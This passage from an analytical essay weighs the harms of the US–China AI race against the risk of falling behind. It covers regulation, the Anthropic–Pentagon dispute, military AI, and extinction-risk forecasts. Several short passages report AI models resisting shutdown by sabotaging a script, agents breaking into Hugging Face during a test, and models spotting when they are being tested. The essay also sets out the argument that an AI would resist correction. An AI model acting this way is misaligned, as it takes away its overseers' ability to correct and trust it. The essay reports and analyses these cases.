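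These campaigns had mixed results. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but he objected mainly that it covered the largest models even in harmless uses and ignored smaller models in dangerous ones. A year later he signed a narrower law. The House passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. The campaigns had more success with President Trump, who ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, citing a race with adversaries. The federal privacy bill that failed in 2022 was also held up by disagreement over whether it should override state laws or let individuals sue.

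Even where the argument about China succeeded in defeating a law, that law might not have prevented the harms people complain about now. SB 1047 dealt with disasters that kill many people or cause at least $500 million in damage, and would have done nothing about electricity bills or suicidal teenagers. There is a stronger case that racing has made surveillance worse, because a federal privacy law could have limited what companies collect and what the government can buy from them.

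It is also unclear whether companies would stop resisting regulation if the race ended. They all claim to want the United States to win but disagree about how, usually in line with their interests. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, wants to sell them abroad and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic sells no chips and wants tighter limits on exports to China. Transformer also doubts that China is in the race that American executives describe. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. If this is right, the companies could go on warning about China whatever China does. Transformer discloses that its main funder has also paid for research centres that influenced American limits on chip exports, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

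### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Competition can also weaken limits that suppliers set for themselves. Anthropic says it was the first company to put a frontier model on classified American government networks. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, it was one of four companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. When the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of their fundamental rights.

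The negotiations collapsed, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

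Altman announced an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said its contract had more safeguards than Anthropic's. The model would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, where it might control autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearance.

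The contract wording that OpenAI published is weaker than the list. It lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes", and it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if the government later loosens them. After criticism, the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies, and the Pentagon confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) objected that outsiders cannot check any of this. OpenAI also told the government that it should not treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

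Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the armed forces of frontier models, because by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. The refusal may have had some effect on the terms, since OpenAI felt it had to explain in public why its own limits were at least as strict as Anthropic's.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports her finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government was unlawfully retaliating against the company. The Pentagon could still buy its AI elsewhere, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, but it could not punish Anthropic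 for disagreeing.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. They held that the law covers unreliable suppliers as well as hostile ones, while the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the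 company could manipulate its military model after delivery.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that other companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

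The military has meanwhile been replacing Claude. In September it planned to move all its classified AI work to other companies by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities".

This dispute shows that a government can punish a supplier for setting limits and find others to do the work. It is less clear that a race with China was the reason. Hegseth presented his "any lawful use" rule as part of the race. But in his November interview, which Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes at length, Michael complained about Anthropic's terms of service and did not cite China to justify the designation. A government without a foreign rival might also refuse to let a contractor decide how it uses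 its tools.

Seventeen former national security officials even cited competition with China in Anthropic's defence. They told the appeals court that the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI during that competition, and mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also quotes their warning that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

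The commercial race explains more. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because several rivals had comparable models and wanted the contracts. Customers, though, moved towards Anthropic. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and some people reportedly deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. Anthropic also didn't depend on the military's money. Its contract was worth at most $200 million in total, or about 1.4 per cent of the $14 billion a year it was earning in February. Hegseth's threat to its business with other contractors was much more serious.

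Even if Anthropic had secured both of its exceptions, the military could probably have gone on using AI much as it did in Iran, because neither exception covers decision-support systems. Michael says that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would be a much broader limit. But whatever the terms were, they didn't stop American forces from using Claude to rank targets in Iran after the talks had failed.

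### Wars and profits without a race

Israel developed its targeting systems because its army wanted more targets than its analysts could find, not to keep up with China. It was fighting Hamas, which has nothing comparable. An agreement between the United States and China to slow down military AI would have given Israeli commanders no reason to change the number of civilians they were willing to kill.

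The commercial race may have helped the Israeli army a little, because the army buys cloud computing and AI from American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon. With fewer competing suppliers, Microsoft's decision might have mattered more. But the army's own intelligence staff developed the Lavender targeting system without needing a frontier model.

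In Ukraine, radio jamming gives both armies a military reason to make drones more autonomous. To use invented numbers, suppose jamming stops 60 of every 100 piloted drones, but only 20 of every 100 that can finish an attack by themselves. If the rest hit their targets, the piloted drones score 40 hits and the autonomous ones 80, so an army that switches needs half as many drones for the same result. This incentive would exist even if the United States and China had never competed over AI.

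This is still an arms race in the ordinary sense, since each side is responding to the other's jamming. Only a ceasefire, or an agreement that both armies kept during the war, would end it. Jamming doesn't make autonomy unavoidable, since both armies also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam and which leaves a person in control until impact. The global AI race affects Ukraine mainly by making powerful chips, like the one in the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, cheap and easy to find.

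Companies would still try to make money if no other country had AI. A chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers talking is profitable whether or not China has a better one. A monopolist would sell it too, and might test it less, because unhappy customers would have nowhere else to go. Employers would replace beginners with software wherever that was cheaper. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

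Data centres are different, because companies build them partly out of fear that a competitor will get the computing power first. Much of the extra cost to PJM's customers comes from data centres that do not exist yet, so building more slowly would probably reduce that cost even if companies eventually built just as many.

The table separates competition between the United States and China from competition between companies, because easing one would not necessarily ease the other. The last column gives the level of confidence that the evidence supports.

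| Harm | If the US–China race eased | If the commercial race eased | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths in American strikes that use AI | Might fall, if officers had more time for tests and checks | Little change | Low: no public case links a death to a skipped test |
| Civilian deaths from AI targeting in Gaza | Little change | Little change | Fairly high: Israel built its systems for its own war |
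| Civilian deaths from autonomous drones in Ukraine | Little change | Little change | Fairly high: jamming gives both armies a reason to use them |
| Electricity costs in PJM | Might fall slightly | Would probably fall | Fairly high: planned data centres raise the price directly |
| Injuries to chatbot users | Little change | Might fall, if companies tested for longer | Low: the evidence of rushed testing is an unproven allegation |
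| Fewer jobs for young workers | Little change | Might shrink slightly | Low: AI's part in the problem is disputed |
| Surveillance | Might fall, if Congress then passed a privacy law | Little change | Low: other disagreements also blocked the law |

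## Would falling behind be worse than the harm of racing?

People who defend the AI race can admit that it does harm and still think that falling behind China would be worse. Some expect the leading country to have a military advantage for a few years, as countries with new weapons often do. Others expect it to become so powerful that its rivals can never catch up. Only the second prediction would justify almost any amount of harm, and it is much harder to believe than the first.

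### The case for racing

A war over Taiwan is the clearest example of what defenders of racing fear. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. If AI let Chinese forces find and destroy American ships and airfields faster than the Americans could respond, China's leaders might decide that an invasion would succeed. An American lead in AI might prevent the war by convincing them that they would lose. Such a war could kill far more people than AI has, and the fear of it doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence.

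Recent wars give this argument some support. In a paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts the boldest claims about AI but accepts that the first army to exploit it well could seize or hold some territory. He compares AI to drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

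AI also helps hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, breaching roughly four. Five months later the company announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. A country that had such a model before its rivals could repair its own software first, or break into theirs. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite both cases as evidence of how much is at stake.

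Politicians describe the danger more broadly. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Vice President JD Vance's warning that if America paused, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, who said that a country behind on AI would fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically too.

The United States could instead try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Dodge and Hochberg, who wrote their paper for a defence think tank, expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from a pause that only its rivals observed. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's rearmament in breach of the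 Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations of nuclear treaties.

Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors would catch the cheating. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and the building will look the same throughout. They would rather deny China the chips, chip-making machines and expertise it needs. They cite estimates that advantages in these areas could last five to ten years, and want the United States to go "as quickly as possible" in the meantime.

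The history they cite is less discouraging than they suggest. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and chose not to stop it, so better inspections would not have helped. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Russia later broke that treaty, and the United States noticed and withdrew in 2019, but by then the agreement had lasted three decades.

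There is also a tension in their argument. They describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that was meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that such systems are developing "a mind of their own", but treat this as a reason to keep the technology from spreading, not as a reason to build it more slowly. The test was artificial and may reveal little about real use. Still, anyone who takes it that seriously should count it as a cost of speed. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude wrote most of the part of their paper that describes the test.)

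### How long would a lead last?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson object to comparing the AI race to the space race. The United States won the space race when it put a man on the Moon, but AI has no equivalent moment. If one army gets a better targeting system this year, the other can get one next year. To make a victory permanent, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They would consider any of these a moral abomination, and they think any official who has this in mind should tell the public.

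Nuclear weapons make such a victory very hard. North Korea is much poorer and weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would probably not change this. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same time, without a rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon's argument gives Americans less reason to fear conquest by China, but it offers little reassurance about Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons.

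A lead may also be short-lived because knowledge spreads. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies can also copy a rival's model by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

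A leader can help its rivals even if it keeps its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that this would improve results, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it was worth a large investment. The release showed that it was, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, so o1 may not fully explain R1, but the case does show how short the lead from a breakthrough may be. American companies can also copy Chinese ones. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. If America fell behind, it could presumably do the same, unless China kept its best work secret.

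Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on advanced chips. Copying these takes factories, huge investment and skills that engineers learn on the job, while much of AI spreads through papers and software. But AI also needs chips, and if the next advances depend mainly on enormous data centres, Dodge and Hochberg could be right about a lead of several years. That would be a good argument for export controls, but not for rushing software into use, because a country can protect its advantage in chips and still take six months to test a targeting system.

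Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson. If each AI system could design a better one, a small lead might become enormous. They doubt this would happen, because returns usually diminish and progress would run into shortages of chips, factories and electricity. China builds power stations much faster than the United States does, but they exaggerate when they write that it added more capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. The capacity China added that year was about a third of the American grid's total.

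How much a lag matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a single number could measure the capability of a country's AI, and a rival is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the rival's AI is about 70 per cent as capable as the leader's, but if it doubles every month, the figure is less than 2 per cent. A six-month lag could therefore be a nuisance or a disaster, and anyone who expects a disaster is relying on a forecast of extremely fast progress.

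### Who uses AI best?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race, but warned that believing in one could lead armies to skimp on testing. He used "arms race" more strictly than most people do, to mean a contest in which each side keeps spending more on weapons because the other does. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and called the contest an "adoption competition".

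That figure may soon be out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, including $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying troops under attack (DefenseScoop, 2026). This is about 3.6 per cent of the total, although much of it would pay for aircraft and logistics rather than AI. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that one office that tests autonomous systems would get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before. This appears to be mostly the same money. But it was a request, and most of it depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill (Breaking Defense, 2026).

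Scharre's main point doesn't depend on the exact percentage. He thinks armies gain more from working out how to use a new technology than from having it first or having the best version. In 1940, for example, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but Germany used its tanks better and won in six weeks.

Pete Hegseth could agree, since his January 2026 memorandum was largely about getting soldiers to use AI. But if skill in using AI matters more than having the newest model, his 30-day deadline for new models is hard to justify. If officials took six months to authorise each model, American forces would fight with models about five months older than under the deadline. That is a disadvantage, but it may be a smaller one than going to war with a system that fails in ways nobody has tested.

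Speed matters more when machines fight machines. Scharre recalled that Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make bad decisions faster than people could make good ones. Each army might then feel forced to remove people from decisions, even if neither wanted to. Scharre worries about a "flash war" that escalates like a sudden stock-market crash. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the power to pause a war. These risks are as good a reason to want an agreement as they are to fear falling behind.

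### An ordinary technology or a decisive one?

Scott Alexander accuses many defenders of racing of inconsistency. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten from before GPT-5, he argues that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. If AI is like these technologies, a country that falls behind can copy the leader and catch up. Even in military technology, most advantages are a matter of degree. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes, though theirs were easier to detect.

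Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI would resemble them only if it crossed some threshold and then improved itself very quickly. A country six months behind might then find that its rival had developed fusion power and starships overnight. But an AI that rewrote itself many times in one night would leave its makers no time to check whether it still did what they wanted. So losing the race is tolerable unless AI is powerful enough to be decisive, in which case even winning may be fatal.

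In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman make a more careful version of this argument. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. They argue that if both conditions held, three dangers would also follow.

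A rival would have good reason to attack before the leader finished its project. The rival might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win and so have no reason to attack, but the race would then be so close that either side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

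The leading country could also lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a machine able to defeat China's armed forces could defeat America's too, and that a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people who commanded the machine would have overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

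These arguments don't prove that racing is irrational. In one of their own examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers that outcome just as bad as losing control, so it builds. A treaty would change the decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent. Alexander relies partly on the fact that everyone he knows who expects a sudden leap also expects doom, but someone could believe that a sudden leap is possible and that engineers will learn to control it in time.

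Even so, people who care mainly about present harms can use the argument without predicting anything about superintelligence. They only have to point out that anyone who defends racing by promising decisive power must also accept the dangers that come with that power.

### A modest advantage in a war that comes soon

A defender of racing can escape the dilemma by making a weaker claim, that even a temporary lead could matter in a war. Alexander concedes that AI "might tip the balance of a badly timed war". The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years, but it was at war when it built its first bombs. If China attacks Taiwan in 2028, catching up by 2030 might be too late for the United States. This claim doesn't depend on a sudden leap or superintelligence, so it can't be dismissed as science fiction. It is also compatible with everything Arbel and Tokson say about how knowledge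 spreads.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a war over Taiwan that would kill 200,000 people. If an American lead in AI cut this to 1.5 per cent, it would save an average of 1,000 lives a year. Nobody has firmly traced that many deaths to competition between the United States and China over AI, so present harms alone would not outweigh the benefit. But if the race raised the chance of war to 2.5 per cent, it would cause an average of 1,000 more deaths a year, so the case for racing depends on whether it lowers or raises the risk of war.

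An AI arms race could make war less likely or more likely. An army with better weapons is more dangerous to attack. But Scharre notes that a general can count the enemy's ships and tanks but can't easily tell whose drone software is better without fighting. An advantage doesn't deter rivals who can't see it, and two armies that both believe they are ahead may both be willing to fight. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack a rival because it wrongly feared that the rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless.

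Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race could be safer, because the danger comes from a long period when governments don't know what their rivals can do, and quick progress would shorten it. But she assumes governments can see roughly how capable each other's systems are, and she admits that a country that was open while its rival kept secrets might lose out. Her argument therefore supports openness at least as much as speed. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects a fast race to make companies and governments careless about safety and security.

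The modest claim also justifies much less than its defenders often want. It supports weapons and defences that would help in a war over Taiwan, such as software that shoots down incoming missiles, but not a commercial race in chatbots or the repeal of privacy rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that sacrificing safety rules to win the race will not make a country secure. Even if he is wrong about some rules, a defender who promises only a modest benefit has to weigh it against the harm, as governments do with other technologies.

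The modest claim also doesn't excuse much of the harm in Gaza and Iran, because those wars were not races against an equal. Commanders may have had other reasons to hurry, such as destroying missiles before Iran could launch them. An army may also want practice with its software before it meets a stronger enemy, but it can practise without relaxing its limits on civilian deaths.

### Holding back alone, together or under inspection

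Some restraint makes sense whatever China does. The United States could give its officers more time to check targets, test its software on independent data and record how AI contributed to each strike. Preventing mistakes in this way would spare civilians and save ammunition, even if China adopted none of these measures. China could not exploit them by cheating, because there would be no agreement to break.

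President Nixon gave up more than that in 1969, when he renounced biological weapons before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then secretly expanded its own programme, as Dodge and Hochberg would expect. But the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it never went back to making biological ones. Holding back unilaterally can therefore be safe even when a rival cheats, as long as the weapon is not essential. Giving up autonomous missile defences unilaterally would be much riskier.

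Companies also have some room to slow down. Dario Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese companies at six to twelve months at most. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, or less if Chinese companies partly follow American releases, since the delay would slow them too. Several long delays could use up much more of it.

If a country would give away something important by holding back alone, both countries have to hold back. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". On 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and for keeping people in command of them. They had also agreed on a direct channel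 for warning each other about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. These measures might stop an accident from becoming a war, but they would not limit what either country builds or deploys.

For meaningful limits, each country would need some way to check that the other is complying. How reliable the checks have to be depends on how bad racing is. In another example from *The Manhattan Trap*, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, so even poor inspections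 might be enough. In the example with the 10 and 20 per cent risks, though, the United States has to be more than 90 per cent sure that China won't build superintelligence. People who disagree about the danger of racing will therefore also disagree about how much cheating is acceptable under a treaty.

Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting the largest training projects. These need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Brundage points out that a chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could compare how much computing a country's chips could have done with how much the country reports. A large gap would suggest a hidden project. Detection would become harder if companies learned to spread training across many small sites or to train with far fewer chips.

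Dodge and Hochberg's own plan faces a similar problem. To deny China advanced chips, the United States has to know where the chips go, and that information would also help it check compliance with a treaty. They admit that enforcement is poor, and cite three men charged in Singapore over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. But a treaty needs better information than an export ban does, because an export ban that some chips evade may still slow China down, while a treaty that missed a secret project could be worse than no treaty.

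Ordinary military AI is much harder to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian software look almost the same from outside, and inspectors who examined the software closely enough to tell the difference could learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading countries and companies form a cartel that visibly marks military AI, perhaps with special hardware. Inspectors could use the marks to identify an army's drone, but not to find out how long an officer spent on a target or how many civilian deaths a commander was willing to accept.

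Investigators and journalists can find out some of this afterwards, as they did in Zaporizhzhia and Gaza. But a government needs to know whether its rival is keeping an agreement before people are harmed. Present harms best support limits on how armies choose and approve targets, which are therefore among the hardest limits to verify. Large training projects are easier to check, but the reason to limit them depends mostly on what future models might do.

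## What do forecasts of superintelligence add, and how good is the evidence for them?

Present harms leave evidence such as wreckage, chat logs and payroll records, and the hard part is usually working out what caused them. People who predict human extinction can't investigate a disaster that hasn't happened, so they rely on trends in what AI can do, laboratory tests, expert judgement and theory. Most of this evidence concerns today's models or what experts believe, and it is hard to tell whether it applies to systems that nobody has built.

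### How AI might kill everyone

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to extinction. One is misuse or accident, which doesn't require superintelligence. For example, researchers have shown that a program for designing medicines could generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. Someone with help from a similar program might one day make a virus deadlier than any in nature.

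The other route is loss of control. The usual argument has five steps:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat.
2. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays switched on and acquires resources, so it will probably seek both.
3. AI that can improve AI may soon become far more capable than people.
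4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist.
5. Because it is so much more capable, they will fail.

Some of this resembles things that have already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test, which OpenAI did not want. In an artificial experiment, OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. But no experiment can show whether people would lose to a machine far more capable than they are, because no such machine exists. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently elsewhere.

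### How fast is AI improving?

METR, a research non-profit in California, measures how long a task an AI model can complete by itself. It gives models software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. If a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people three hours, its 80 per cent time horizon is three hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

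The horizon doubled in 18 days only because METR happened to add a much stronger model. If it kept doubling that fast, AI would complete software projects that take a person more than 20 working years by the end of December. METR's results since 2019 suggest that the horizon has doubled about every seven months, and faster since 2024. Even at the slower rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

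The institute's panel expected less. Its median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching a horizon of eight hours by 2030. Its superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put the date at 2028. The experts predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos nearly reached that before the survey closed.

A long horizon on software tasks doesn't make a model dangerous, though. METR's tasks have clear goals and a way to check the result, which many real jobs lack. An 80 per cent success rate is also low for long plans, because a model that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with nobody correcting its mistakes, would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. METR also has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes a similar complaint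 about other tests, such as the bar exam, which a model can pass even though answering exam questions is unlike a lawyer's daily work.

### When do experts expect it?

The same panel forecast AGI, using a demanding definition. A commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for that agreement is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

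AI Impacts, the group where Katja Grace works, has been surveying AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. Quoting only one of these dates leaves out half of the result. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. AI Impacts could not fully explain it either.

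In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, points out that people have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. He thinks the date keeps moving back, staying near enough to attract investment and far enough away to postpone accountability. He is right about the early predictions, but recent forecasts have not moved back. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date of about 2040 to 2050, from answers collected a few years earlier. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date for machines doing every task moved closer, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came just after ChatGPT's release, however, so researchers may have been reacting to the same excitement as everyone else.

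Predicting AGI does not mean predicting extinction. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Someone who expects a positive effect can still fear a small chance of disaster.

### How likely do they think extinction is?

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. The question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so headlines about a chance of AI killing everyone overstate the result.

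The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who chose to attend an event at Harvard. Their median answer to a nearly identical question before the event was about 50 per cent. Estimates from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament were much lower, but they covered only extinction before 2100.

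| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | About 50% | 50.5% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
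| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of doom from below 0.01 per cent, by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though they don't all mean the same thing by doom. In video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another interviewee, put it at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and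 admits that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

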